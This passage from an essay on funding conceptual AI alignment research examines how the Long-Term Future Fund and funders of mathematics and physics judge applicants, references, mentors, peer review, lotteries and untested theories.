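Her next step matters more. She proposes to judge an agent by its whole policy for choosing what to report, and to compare what the operators decide with what they would have decided after seeing all ten readings. This follows directly from the counterexample, but operators of a real system could not read everything. If she had said only that she would keep looking for a better definition, the funder should have paid her to write up the counterexample and ended the grant.

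The funder gives her $60,000 for six months instead of the full year. She agrees to publish the counterexample and the rejected definitions in the first month so that the two other groups can use them. By the end, she should have a definition that excludes the factory agent but still allows an honest agent to summarise. She does not have to prove a theorem. If her new definition allows the factory agent, or excludes every agent that leaves anything out, the funder will not renew again unless she shows that the failure rules out more than her own proposal.

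## Judging the applicant: past conceptual work, references and mentors

In the renewal example, the funder had a year of the mathematician's work to judge. With a first application, a funder often has only the applicant's earlier writing and the opinions of people who know them, and it may have little time. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* grant report, Ozzie Gooen, a guest manager at the fund, estimated that a typical $20,000 project might take ten hours to evaluate. Ten hours is enough to read some of an applicant's posts and talk to two referees, but not to learn an unfamiliar branch of mathematics.

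The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) is a good source of cases because from 2019 its managers publicly explained many of their grants, often disclosing their doubts and personal connections to the applicant. Oliver Habryka, who wrote many of the longest explanations, said he tried to give the reasons that had actually convinced him, even when other reasons would have been easier to defend. The explanations cover successful applications, so they show what persuaded the managers but not whether they turned down better theorists.

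### Four decisions about theorists

In early 2019 Alex Turner, a doctoral student in computer science who supported himself by teaching, asked for money to spend more time on alignment. He wanted to define what it means for an agent to have an impact on its environment. With a good definition, someone could build a paperclip-making machine that makes a few thousand paperclips and stops, instead of turning everything it can reach into paperclips. Turner's approach penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue other goals.

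In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* report, Habryka recommended $30,000 for Turner, although he thought research on impact measures was very unlikely to make much progress on the core of the alignment problem. He liked how Turner worked. Turner had reviewed mathematics textbooks in public, started on open problems before he had finished studying, and asked for criticism early. But Habryka would not have recommended the grant, or at least not one this large, if other researchers he trusted hadn't been excited about the impact measures themselves. Some researchers he spoke to shared his doubts, so he still had to decide whose opinion to follow.

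Turner received another $30,000 in 2020 and again in 2021. In 2020 Habryka was still sceptical, but Turner's results had made the approach seem more tractable to him, and he was more confident that Turner understood its philosophical problems. This is fairly good evidence, because the work had partly changed the mind of someone who expected little from it, although Habryka was also judging a grant he had recommended himself. The 2021 grant is weaker evidence, because Habryka had already looked closely at the two earlier applications and did not investigate much further.

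Public writing mattered more in the decision to give John Wentworth his first grant. In November 2019 he received $30,000 to develop a theory of abstraction, which is about how a reasoner can ignore most details of the world and still predict what it cares about. One of Habryka's main reasons for the grant was that Wentworth was actively posting his ideas on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, where several leading researchers had engaged with them. Wentworth had also attended a summer programme at MIRI, whose researchers were excited about the directions he proposed.

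By 2021 Wentworth had published many articles, and he asked for $35,000 to test what he called the natural abstraction hypothesis. This is roughly the idea that human concepts summarize the world so naturally that a trained AI system would probably form similar ones. Four of the six fund managers gave the application the highest possible score. Evan Hubinger, a MIRI researcher and guest manager at the fund, wrote that he would have supported Wentworth even if he had not found the project exciting. He thought researchers who have done good work should have "a sort of tenure", so that they feel free to pursue ideas that excite nobody else.

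Granting tenure for earlier work makes sense if grantmakers are bad at recognising new ideas, but it depends on judging the earlier work well. Hubinger supported his own opinion of Wentworth with those of Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who also worked at MIRI. All three were well placed to judge whether the research was good agent foundations work. But their agreement is weak evidence for a funder who doubts, as Dewey did, that agent foundations would help with real AI systems.

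Alex Zhu, another LTFF manager, relied mostly on conversation. In April 2019 he recommended $30,000 for each of three people doing independent deconfusion research. Anand Srinivasan wanted to prove which thoughts an AI system can and cannot have, given its design and training. For example, AlphaGo can represent patterns on a Go board but not a plan to take over the world. Nikhil Kunapuli was looking for concepts of safe exploration in biology, because most mutations destroy neither the organism nor its ecosystem. David Girardo was looking for the basic building blocks of hierarchical abstractions, using several branches of mathematics and theoretical neuroscience.

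Zhu stated no doubts and gave nearly the same reasons for all three: their directions were promising, and he learned a lot about AI safety whenever he talked to them. A long conversation tests understanding, because someone who only half understands a definition will usually struggle to answer questions about it. But it also tests whether the applicant can interest one particular listener. Zhu had co-founded a software company with Srinivasan, which gave him unusually good evidence of how Srinivasan worked and an obvious reason to think well of him. He expected MIRI researchers to assess all three people's work afterwards, which would at least have provided a second opinion.

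Adam Gleave, a fund manager who was also a doctoral student in AI safety, was more doubtful about a $60,000 grant to Adam Shimi in 2021. Shimi had a doctorate in the theory of distributed computing and wanted to spend a year formalising goal-directedness, or what it means for a system to pursue a goal. Gleave didn't expect anyone to find a definition everybody would accept, but thought trying would expose hidden assumptions. He worried that Shimi's earlier research had only six citations, and admitted he didn't know distributed computing well enough to judge the papers himself.

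Gleave therefore relied mainly on Shimi's recent writing about AI, especially a review of the literature on goal-directedness. This was probably right, since the review was much closer to the proposed work. It showed that Shimi understood other people's definitions, but producing a better one takes a different skill.

### How well a record predicts results

In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Nuño Sempere (2021) used public information to rate how 23 grants had turned out after at least two years. Six had been more successful than expected, five about as successful, and three less successful than hoped. Three had failed, and he found very little information about the remaining six. So between 11 and 17 of the 23 grants (48% to 74%) at least met expectations, depending on those six. Sempere himself put the success rate at 30 to 40%, and thought this might be about right for a fund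 that takes risks in the hope of a few large successes.

Sempere also observed that grantees who had done similar work before seemed to do significantly better. This is only weak evidence for using past work as a proxy, because the grants paid for many kinds of project, including educational videos and a community centre in Moscow, and he usually relied on a brief web search to assess them. People who already publish online are easier to find, so this method would favour them even if everyone had done equally good work. When he followed up with some of the grantees who seemed to have produced nothing, he found work that was unpublished or hard to find, so a theorist with two years of unpublished notes could easily have looked like a failure.

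We also can't tell from Sempere's ratings how Zhu's three theorists did, because Sempere published only two individual assessments, of the videos and the community centre. He kept the others private, partly to spare people whose projects had failed.

Sempere thought his observation suggested a model in which people work on a problem for free, show that they can do it, and get paid later. He added that this has tradeoffs. It excludes people who can't afford to work for free, and it rewards a particular kind of publicity. When Habryka recommended a grant to the researcher David Manheim, he wrote that he probably wouldn't have done so without Manheim's record of public discussion. The mathematician in proposal B might have ten excellent journal papers and still lack such a record.

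The LTFF sometimes funded people with almost no track record. In 2021 it gave $2,491 to Marc-Everin Carauleanu, whom its managers barely knew, to study how altruism evolved in humans and what this might teach alignment researchers. Hubinger liked the idea, knew Carauleanu's collaborator, and was impressed by his conversation with Carauleanu. The standard for funding was also slightly lower because the grant was small. Grants like this are a cheap way for a fund to find people outside its network, if those people hear about the fund and apply.

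### What two references are worth

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10% of applicants are promising theorists, and that a referee recommends 80% of the promising ones and 20% of the others. A recommendation then multiplies the odds that an applicant is promising by 4, which raises the probability from 10% to about 31%. A second referee's recommendation raises it to 64% if the two reached their opinions separately, but adds nothing if the second simply repeated the first's opinion.

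Before any reference, the odds that an applicant is promising are 1 to 9, or 10%. One recommendation raises them to 4 to 9, or about 31%. A second, independent recommendation raises them to 16 to 9, or 64%. But if the second referee is only repeating the first, the chance stays at 31%.

| References | Effect on the odds | Chance that the applicant is promising |
|---|---|---|
| None | × 1 | 10% |
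| One | × 4 | 31% |
| Two, the second repeating the first | × 4 | 31% |
| Two, the second partly relying on the first | × 4 × 2 | 47% |
| Two, independent | × 4 × 4 | 64% |

In a small field, it is easy to mistake one opinion for several. When Habryka recommended a $50,000 LTFF grant to MIRI in 2019, he had his own reasons, including his surprise at how well logical induction worked. But he also gave weight to MIRI's support from Open Philanthropy and other funders he trusted. Open Philanthropy had renewed its support in 2017 largely because one reader was enthusiastic about the same result. Another funder who treated Open Philanthropy and the LTFF as independent references for MIRI would have counted some of that reader's enthusiasm twice.

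A funder can reduce this problem by asking each referee which of the applicant's work they have read and how they first heard of the applicant. It can also consult people the applicant did not choose, since an applicant who knows ten researchers can probably name two who like their work. Wentworth's forum posts had an advantage here because he couldn't choose who replied to them.

### Mentors

A mentor has often watched the applicant deal with a failed idea, which a finished paper rarely shows. But the mentor may recommend the applicant because they want an assistant or like the applicant. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that mentors recommend 95% of promising applicants and 60% of the others. If an applicant has a 10% chance of being promising, a recommendation raises it only to about 15%, while a refusal lowers it to about 1%. A funder should therefore give more weight to a mentor's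 hesitation than to their praise.

The LTFF has nevertheless given mentors a lot of weight. In 2019 it gave Joe Collman $10,000 to study debate between AI systems as a safety method, based mostly on referrals and testimonials. Habryka trusted David Krueger, an alignment researcher who had agreed to guide Collman, and thought that having someone work on what Krueger considered important was worth the small sum.

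Two years later the fund gave David Reber $3,273 to build a working version of a cautious agent that Michael Cohen and others had described mathematically. Hubinger suspected that the agent's theoretical guarantees would fail in deep learning. He supported the grant mainly because Cohen had a strong record, and argued that the reasons for giving Cohen a sort of tenure also applied to someone working directly with him. Cohen's record is decent evidence that the problem was worth working on, but much weaker evidence that Reber could solve it.

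A funder can also make an applicant less dependent on the mentor. John Salvatier, who was studying how experts pass on their skills, asked the LTFF for money to hire Connor Flexman. Habryka lived in the same house as Flexman and had seen no externally verifiable evidence of his competence, so he was more hesitant than usual. He recommended giving $20,000 directly to Flexman, so that he could switch to another project if he couldn't contribute much to Salvatier's.

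These connections worried some donors. In the comments on Habryka's *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019), the forum version of the April report, one reader restated an earlier complaint as a general rule that grantmakers should take no part in grants to their friends. The fund was less strict. In answer to the question *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, one manager said that if a conflicted manager's vote had affected the decision, the managers described the conflict in the public explanation and sometimes added a second manager's assessment.

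By 2021 the fund was excluding some managers with conflicts of interest from decisions. Hubinger was Shimi's mentor, so he did not vote on Shimi's grant or join the final discussion. This removed a likely source of bias, but it also left the discussion without the manager who knew Shimi's work best. Gleave could still take into account that Hubinger was spending about an hour a week on Shimi. That is better evidence than a letter, because few people would spend that much time on someone they thought had little to offer.

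### Trial grants and summer programmes

If the existing evidence about an applicant is poor, a funder can fund work that will provide more. The LTFF did this with Tegan McCaslin, who studied AI forecasting and strategy, where results are about as hard to measure as in alignment theory. When Habryka recommended her first $30,000 in April 2019, he had read only a little of her research. He wrote that he would want to read much more if she asked for another grant for solo work in six months. In November he recommended $40,000, after seeing promising drafts and hearing from researchers she had worked with. In 2021 the fund gave her $80,401, this time mainly because of the work she had produced.

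The work from the first two grants gave the fund a better basis for deciding on the third, but it took two years. The main results by then were a report comparing bird and primate brains and a draft comparing how well evolution and deep learning produce cognitive abilities. After six months, the fund could have judged little more than early drafts.

Short trials are probably even less informative for theory. Suppose a funder thinks a theorist has a 30% chance of being promising. In six months, a promising theorist has a 20% chance of producing a clear result, and anyone else has a 5% chance. If no result appears, the funder's estimate falls only to about 27%. If the chances over two years are 60% and 15%, the absence of a result would lower the estimate to about 17%. These figures are invented, but if good theorists usually have nothing to show after six months, a trial of that length can't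 separate them from the rest.

A long trial can still be cheap if the applicant accepts a low income. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* report, Zhu expected a $30,000 grant to pay for roughly a year and a half of Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's research on self-reference. MIRI had offered him an internship, and he was to report regularly to its researchers, so the fund could follow his thinking without demanding a theorem. However, a grant of this size only suits people who can live on about $20,000 a year.

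A summer programme is a shorter and more intensive trial. MIRI's programme let newcomers propose ideas to its researchers, who could later act as referees. Daniel Demski attended in 2017 and 2018, and discussions there led to a joint paper on the foundations of decision theory. In late 2019 the LTFF gave him $30,000 to finish the paper and continue with agent foundations. Habryka cited testimonials from people Demski had worked with at MIRI and several researchers' interest in his ideas.

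A referee who has worked with an applicant for a few weeks in a training programme learns more about them than an interviewer does. But the organisation that runs the programme also admits the participants, teaches them what good research looks like and recommends some of them to funders. A funder who treats admission to the programme and a testimonial from it as separate evidence is counting the same organisation's judgement twice.

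AI Safety Camp, which runs a similar programme for a wider range of projects, puts selected applicants into small research teams. In 2019 its organisers credited the first camps with two conference papers, several software projects and about ten blog posts, and with helping several people enter the field sooner. Habryka noted that everyone at the second camp had produced something, but he could not find any alignment researcher who had commented on the work. Before recommending another $85,000 in 2021, he surveyed some former participants. Several reported large benefits and none reported substantial harm, though he was still concerned about the lack of mentors. Without a comparison with similar people who didn't attend, it is hard to tell whether the camp improves researchers or just selects those who would have done well anyway.

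### Who should do the judging

Critics argue that hardly any grantmakers at AI safety funders have awarded grants outside effective altruism, the movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. Other philanthropies often publish criteria and have a panel score applications against each one. The critics think AI safety grantmakers rely on informal impressions instead, and can't easily learn from their mistakes because nobody observes how much a grant reduced risk. They want applications scored against written criteria, with grantmakers free to overrule the scores if they explain why.

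This criticism is mainly about AI governance, where a funder can count meetings with legislators or changes to a bill. Even there, some grantmakers object that cost-effectiveness is too hard to calculate, that applicants would try to maximize their scores, and that a fund benefits from managers with different principles. These objections are stronger for theory, because a score for "quality of the definition" is a matter of opinion, unlike a count of clean beds in a homeless shelter.

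Written criteria could still help grantmakers assess the evidence about people. Grantmakers could record on a form what they have read, who else has checked the work of applicants they know personally, and whether the referees are independent. Zhu's almost identical reasons for three theorists would have looked inadequate on such a form. Experience at another foundation might have led him to ask for more, but it would not have helped him judge Girardo's mathematics.

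Some alignment researchers want to shift funding decisions from professional grantmakers to experienced researchers. Under one proposal, each established researcher would receive five tokens, each of which would support a newcomer for two years, perhaps longer if the work went well. The researcher would meet the newcomer occasionally and judge how their thinking developed, without requiring a detailed agenda. An insightful criticism would count as much as a constructive idea. This suits conceptual work because someone who has struggled with a problem can often tell whether a newcomer understands why it is hard, even if the newcomer's own proposal fails.

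Sceptics reply that funders have already given many early-career grants without any field-changing result, and that easy money attracts people who mainly want the money, so funders should raise their standards. Supporters of the tokens answer that most of those grants were too short and came with too little guidance to test the idea. They seem right, but a proper test would be expensive. If 20 researchers each had five tokens, and each token funded one newcomer at $60,000 a year, the scheme would cost $6 million a year, or $12 million over two years.

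Someone would also have to choose the 20 researchers. When Habryka asked alignment researchers about Turner's impact measures, some were excited and others thought the work would lead nowhere. Giving most of the tokens to either group would have decided the outcome before Turner applied. Giving researchers more power would improve the technical judgement, but whoever hands out the tokens would still decide which kinds of theory get funded.

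The LTFF tried a compromise in 2020 by turning researchers into grantmakers. After Zhu left, it looked for managers with strong backgrounds in AI safety and strategy research to evaluate such grants more carefully. Its *Long Term Future Fund September 2020 Grants* report announced that Gleave and Asya Bergal had joined, each after a trial lasting one grant round. Gleave's account of Shimi shows how far this helped, since he could assess a literature review on goal-directedness himself but not papers from a neighbouring part of computer science.

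### Current practice

Funders now combine these proxies in different ways. At the LTFF, one manager investigates each application and scores it from −5 to +5. Others may add their own scores, and the fund approves the grant if the average is high enough. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues noted in *July 2021* that public reports had become optional for grantees, so outsiders can now check fewer of these judgements.

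In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy relied heavily on applicants' records for research on agents. By contrast, shortlisted newcomers could get a mentor's help through UK AISI's expert sponsors without already knowing one, and the mentor did not make the funding decision.

Small funders still leave the decision to a few people. At the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research charity, three fund managers decide on grants. In March 2026 the charity paid Tim Parker £1,200 for research on acausal interactions between advanced AI agents, in which agents that cannot affect each other still take each other's likely choices into account. If the managers worked at Gooen's rate of ten hours per $20,000, they would have spent less than an hour on this application and would have had to rely largely on what they already knew about the applicant and the topic.

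## What the funding of mathematics and theoretical physics shows

Like alignment funders, public agencies and private foundations pay for research that nobody can test soon. They have supported pure mathematics and speculative physics for decades, using written criteria and panels of outside experts. Economists and sociologists have measured how well some of these methods work, though mostly in medicine.

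### How funders judge work that promises no product

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) does not require mathematicians applying under *MPS Mathematical Sciences Research Programs (MPS MathSci)* (2026), a call posted in August, to promise "a near-term product, deployment, or commercial outcome". The agency planned to make 400 to 600 awards from about $200 million, an average of $333,000 to $500,000 each.

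NSF judges proposals in every field on the same two criteria: intellectual merit, which is a project's potential to advance knowledge, and broader impacts, which is its potential to benefit society. Broader impacts is similar to the theory of change that alignment funders ask for, but a mathematician can meet it much more easily. Peter March, writing as director of NSF's mathematics division, explained that not every proposal had to show every kind of impact. The 2026 call's measures of success include publications, trained students and new techniques, and a proposal has to advance only one of the listed measures. A topologist can therefore win a grant without explaining how anyone would use her theorem. The mathematician in proposal B could not do so at UK AISI, because it wanted a pathway to real applications.

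NSF can be relaxed because mathematics has its own ways of checking results. Older NSF guidance asked reviewers to consider how applicants "will know if they succeed". A number theorist can answer that she will have proved a conjecture her colleagues already care about, and that a journal's referees will have checked the proof.

NSF also defends pure mathematics by pointing out that research in algebra and number theory now underpins cryptography, an application nobody could foresee at the time. This argument has the same weakness as Soares's appeal to Shannon and Bayes, because people remember the successes. But NSF makes at least 400 awards in a round and needs only a few of them to matter, whereas an alignment funder with five theory grants can't count on any of them mattering.

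The European Research Council (ERC) also funds any field of science, but it gives larger grants and considers the applicant more closely. A Starting Grant pays up to €1.5 million over five years to someone who defended a doctorate within the past ten years. The ERC (2026) expects applicants to have shown potential for independence, for example by publishing an important paper without their doctoral supervisor.

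Reviewers for the European Research Council (ERC) used to score the project and the applicant from 1 to 5 each, and some panels ranked proposals by the total. A famous researcher with a 5 for reputation and a 3 for the project would then tie with an unknown one with a 3 for reputation and a 5 for the project. Leptin (2024), writing as the ERC's president in *Evaluation of research proposals*, explained why the council stopped this. Reviewers now score the project before they look at the applicant's record. They then describe the applicant in words, from "outstanding" to "non-competitive", and panels can use only the project score to rank proposals before they meet. The ERC considered hiding applicants' identities, but thought reviewers could hardly judge whether an anonymous person was able to do the work.

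The ERC went further in 2026, when it began asking applicants to set out their idea in five pages and left feasibility to the second step of review. This protects ambitious ideas from being rejected early on practical grounds.

An alignment funder could copy this order of reading with almost no extra effort. A manager who doesn't know the applicant could score the idea before learning who proposed it. But this only works if the manager understands the idea. When Habryka was unsure about Turner's impact measures, he had to ask other researchers, and they disagreed.

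Leptin's other main point is that the ERC refuses to score economic or societal impact because doing so would put curiosity-driven research at a disadvantage. An alignment funder would find this policy harder to copy, because it exists to have a particular effect on the world and can't leave that effect out of its criteria.

The Simons Foundation, a private funder of mathematics and basic science, went further towards funding people. Its Investigator awards supported outstanding theorists for five years and sometimes for five more. Renewal depended on the investigator's scientific impact, according to Simons Foundation's *Simons Investigators*. Universities nominated the candidates. UC Santa Cruz's *Limited Submission* (2021) told staff that the foundation would judge nominees on their potential for innovative work in the coming years, and University of Colorado Boulder's *Simons Investigators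 in Mathematics, Physics, Astrophysics and Computer Science* added that nominees should not know about the nomination. This made it hard for candidates to tailor a proposal to the judges, but it also excluded theorists whom no university wanted to nominate.

The foundation has discontinued these awards, but it still rewards past work through sabbatical funding. Simons Foundation's *Simons Fellows in Mathematics* bases selection on the applicant's accomplishments over five years and the potential impact of the sabbatical. The foundation's *Targeted Grants in MPS*, an open call with no deadline, funds high-risk theoretical work for up to five years. Staff first assess a letter of intent for suitability and novelty, and respond within four months.

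Simons has sometimes asked for milestones too. Its 2015 call for large collaborations, reprinted in Philanthropy New York's *Simons Foundation Invites LOIs for Significant Mathematical, Theoretical Studies* (2015), accepted conceptual questions if there was "little doubt" that an answer would be a major scientific milestone. Applicants also had to define initial goals for measuring progress. MIRI could have defined such goals, but it would have failed the first requirement with almost any mixed panel, because informed people had serious doubts about whether its questions mattered.

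The Foundational Questions Institute (FQxI) deliberately funds questions that many physicists consider too speculative, such as what the apparent impossibility of time travel implies. Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre founded it in 2006, and it has provided over $29 million in funding so far, according to its page *How we make a difference*. Its *FAQs* say that reviewers ask whether a proposal is topical, foundational and unconventional, then rate its expected scientific impact per dollar. A project with a small chance of success can do well if success would be important enough, as in the comparison of the network project with the agent project.

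FQxI normally recommends that scientists spend only 15% to 40% of their time on such work, because it might harm their chances of promotion. This also helps the funder, because a physicist who keeps an ordinary research job continues to produce work that other physicists can judge, and has a job to fall back on if the speculative project fails. Many independent alignment researchers have no other research that their peers can judge and no other job to fall back on.

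Some of FQxI's questions have become testable. In March 2026, physicists used XENONnT, a detector sensitive to rare events, to tighten the limits on one family of theories about why a quantum measurement has a single outcome. FQxI paid for part of the research. But funding for foundational questions is unreliable even in physics. FQxI runs its major grant rounds only when it can find the money, and the John Templeton Foundation's *Mathematical & Physical Sciences* programme, which also supports work on foundational concepts, restricts its 2026 cycle to experimental and observational projects.

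| Funder | What reviewers mainly judge | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| NSF, mathematics | Potential to advance knowledge and to benefit society | US universities, nonprofit research organisations and tribal nations |
| ERC, Starting Grant | The project's ambition, then the applicant's ability to carry it out | Researchers within ten years of a doctorate, with a European host institution |
| Simons, Targeted Grants | Suitability and novelty, then a full proposal | Researchers with a tenured, tenure-track or equivalent post |
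| FQxI, major grants | Whether the work is foundational and unconventional; expected impact per dollar | Researchers and science communicators with a nonprofit host |

Much of the judging happens before anyone reads a proposal, through the entry requirements in the last column. A university that hires a mathematician has usually read her papers and asked several experts about her. NSF and Simons can rely on that vetting, while the LTFF often had to start from an applicant's forum posts and two conversations. An alignment funder that copied the written criteria of NSF and Simons without their entry requirements would miss this vetting. If it copied the entry requirements as well, it would lose people like Wentworth, who built his reputation outside a university.

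### Whether reviewers agree

The National Science Board (2026), which oversees NSF, concluded in February that competition with expert review is the best way to award research money. That may be true, but independent experiments suggest that the outcome depends heavily on which experts read a proposal.

For *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon had new experts rate 150 proposals that NSF had already decided on, 50 each from chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. NSF had funded half and declined half. If the new experts' ratings had decided funding, about a quarter of the decisions would have changed. Coin tosses would have changed about half, so the result was about midway between perfect agreement and chance.

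Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) found even less agreement in medicine. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, 43 experienced reviewers assessed 25 cancer research applications to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more similar than scores for different applications. Reviewers also disagreed about how many weaknesses should lower a score by a point. However, NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, and reviewers might have agreed much more if the set had included some that were plainly bad.

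The physics proposals in the Cole study come closest to theory, but they were in solid-state physics, which has plenty of experiments. None of these samples included pure mathematics, where reviewers may agree more because they share clearer standards. Conceptual alignment work probably has less clear standards and less agreement among reviewers. The two outsiders who read MIRI's delays paper in 2016 disagreed about whether its main result would take days or months to reproduce.

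More reviewers would make average scores more consistent. Suppose, for illustration, that any two experts' scores on theory proposals have a correlation of 0.2, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. If two separate groups of *n* experts each average their scores, a standard formula gives the correlation between the averages as 0.2*n* / (1 + 0.2(*n* − 1)).

| Experts in each group | Correlation between the two averages |
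|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 0.71 |

NSF usually consults three or more outside experts on a proposal. Ten would be much better, but in a field as small as agent foundations, a funder could soon run out of qualified reviewers. Experts who agree may also be wrong, since those with similar training may share a mistake.

In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016), Kevin Boudreau, Eva Guinan, Karim Lakhani and a colleague had 142 researchers each score 15 short medical proposals. The evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own expertise. A specialist may see real faults that others miss, so the harsher score could be the more accurate one. But a funder who sends familiar proposals to generalists and unfamiliar ones to specialists will not get comparable scores.

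### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers' average score might be informative even if they disagree. In *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), Danielle Li and Leila Agha followed more than 130,000 NIH grants that began between 1980 and 2008. Among funded projects, a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 19% fewer high-impact publications. This held after they controlled for the applicant's earlier publications, grants, institution and career stage, so reviewers had apparently seen something in the proposals that the applicant's record did not show.

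Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall (2016) then looked only at the 102,740 grants in these data with scores in the best 20%. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, they reported that scores within this group barely predicted which grants would be productive. Together, the two findings suggest that reviewers can separate strong proposals from middling ones but cannot rank the strong ones. Ranking the strong ones is the most important task when a funder can support only one application in ten.

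An alignment funder can reasonably use expert scores to reject weak proposals, but it should be much less willing to choose between good theorists based on a half-point difference. Both papers also measured success mainly by citations. Citations in biomedicine are an imperfect sign that other scientists found the work useful, but in agent foundations, twenty researchers could cite one another for years without affecting any AI system. Even scores that predicted citations perfectly would therefore not answer Dewey's question.

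### Longer grants to people

*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared 73 investigators funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI) with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on ordinary grants. HHMI appoints biomedical researchers for several years, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction. NIH grants are typically shorter and pay for a specified project.

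They estimated that HHMI support increased the number of papers by 39% and nearly doubled the number among the most-cited 1%. The investigators also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work. This is what one would expect if they were taking more risks, and a funder who wants a few important results should accept the additional failures.

The study was not a randomised experiment. HHMI picks people it expects to do well, and its selectors may have noticed promise that the study's statistical adjustments could not capture. HHMI investigators also got more money, more freedom and better feedback, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the length of the appointment. Every scientist in the comparison already had an excellent record, so the results support Hubinger's idea of a sort of tenure for people like Wentworth much better than they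 support long grants for newcomers.

Evidence from mathematics is less encouraging about output, though not necessarily about its value. In *Prizes and Productivity*, George Borjas and Kirk Doran (2015) compared winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, with comparable contenders who did not win. Both groups published at similar rates until the award. Afterwards the medallists published less, and nearly half of the decline came from their moving into unfamiliar subjects. The medal differs from a grant because it brings fame more than money. But the medallists did use their freedom to explore, which a funder who only counted papers would have missed.

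Even a generous funder that asks for risky research may not select the people who do it. In *Do Funding Agencies Select and Enable Risky Research*, Reinhilde Veugelers, Jian Wang and Paula Stephan (2022) measured how unusually ERC applicants' publications combined earlier work. Applicants with a history of unusual work were less likely to win, especially early in their careers, even though the council had told its panels to look for high-risk research. The ERC has since changed its scoring, and Leptin thought the phrase "high-risk, high-gain" had confused evaluators.

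### Drawing lots

If reviewers can't rank good proposals, a funder could use a partial lottery. Experts remove unsound or unsuitable proposals and sometimes pick a few outstanding ones to fund. The funder then chooses among the rest at random. The Health Research Council of New Zealand has done this with its Explorer Grants, which fund unconventional medical research, and the ERC has discussed the idea.

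Lotteries might also save effort. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, by Kevin Gross and Carl Bergstrom (2019), uses the economic theory of contests to compare the value of funded research with the time everyone spends on proposals. When a funder can support only a few applications, the wasted effort may be about as large as the benefit. Gross and Bergstrom suggest either a partial lottery or funding people for past success. Mengyao Liu and colleagues (2020) surveyed applicants in New Zealand for *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*. Most of the 126 who replied said the lottery had not changed how long they spent on their applications, which is not quite what the model would predict. About 63% accepted a lottery for Explorer Grants but only 40% for other kinds of grant, and winners liked it more than unsuccessful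 applicants did.

A survey can't show whether lotteries produce better science, but lotteries could produce better evidence about reviewing. UK AISI shortlisted 101 projects and funded 60. If it had funded the best 40 outright and chosen 20 of the next 40 by lottery, it could have compared the 20 winners with the 20 similar losers a few years later. That would have shown what its money had achieved more clearly than an ordinary grant round can.

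A lottery suits conceptual alignment research only if there are enough sound proposals. Someone still has to decide which proposals are sound, and that is often the hard part in this field. If a fund receives six theory applications and its advisers can follow only two, a lottery would hide the fact that nobody had judged the other four.

### Why physicists trust untested theories

Grant reviewers usually decide whether a project is worth trying. Theoretical physicists sometimes go further and come to believe a theory before anyone can test it. Richard Dawid, a philosopher of science who trained as a physicist, tried to explain this in *String Theory and the Scientific Method* (2013). His main case was string theory, which describes particles as tiny vibrating strings. No experiment has confirmed it, but many able physicists have considered it very promising. Dawid thought they had three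 reasonable grounds:

1. **No alternatives found.** Capable people have looked hard for another theory that solves the same problem, without success.
2. **Past success of the tradition.** Physicists trusted earlier theories in the same line of research on similar grounds, and experiments later confirmed them.
3. **Unexpected explanations.** The theory explains things that its inventors were not trying to explain.

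The Higgs boson is his best example. Theorists proposed it in 1964, and experimenters at CERN announced its discovery in 2012. Many particle physicists had been confident for decades that it existed, because nobody had a satisfactory alternative and the rest of the theory had passed repeated tests. String theory is an example of unexpected explanation. Physicists first developed it to describe the force that holds atomic nuclei together, then found that it contained a particle with the properties expected of a carrier of gravity.

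In *The No Alternatives Argument*, Dawid, Stephan Hartmann and Jan Sprenger (2015) put the first ground in mathematical form. Nobody knows how many rival theories are possible. If only a few are, the existing theory is more likely to be right and a search for rivals is more likely to fail. A failed search is therefore evidence for the existing theory.

For example, with invented numbers, suppose a theory is equally likely to have few possible rivals or many. It has a 50% chance of being right if rivals are few and a 5% chance if they are many, or 27.5% overall. A thorough search would find no rivals 80% of the time if there are few and 20% of the time if there are many. If the search finds none, the chance that rivals are few rises to 80%, and the theory's chance of being right rises to 41%. If instead only a handful of people looked briefly, and would have found no rivals 95% of the time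 if there are few and 85% of the time if there are many, their failure to find one raises the theory's chance of being right only to about 29%.

George Ellis and Joe Silk argued in *Defend the integrity of physics* (2014) that science would lose its authority if physicists accepted theories because they were elegant and explained a lot. In *The Dangers of Non-Empirical Confirmation*, Carlo Rovelli, who works on a rival to string theory, accepted that theorists have always used such arguments to choose what to work on. But he objected to calling this confirmation, because it blurs the difference between a promising idea and a tested one. Supersymmetry illustrates that difference. It predicts a heavier partner for each known particle, and many theorists expected the Large Hadron Collider to find these partners, but it has not.

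The philosopher Kyle Stanford had raised a deeper problem in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists have repeatedly failed to imagine the theory that later replaced theirs, so their failure to think of a rival is weak evidence that none exists. Dawid's answer depends on the second ground. If theories without known rivals have usually survived testing in a field, its researchers can trust their failure to find a rival a little more. This argument helps in particle physics up to the Higgs boson. It is less clear that the same record supports trust in string theory, which concerns energies far beyond any experiment so far.

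Funders can also cause a lack of alternatives. In *The Trouble with Physics* (2006), the physicist Lee Smolin complained that string theorists held so many of the jobs in fundamental theory that young physicists had little chance to develop anything else. If a funder supports only one approach and then keeps funding it because no rival has appeared, it is partly treating its own earlier decision as evidence for that approach.

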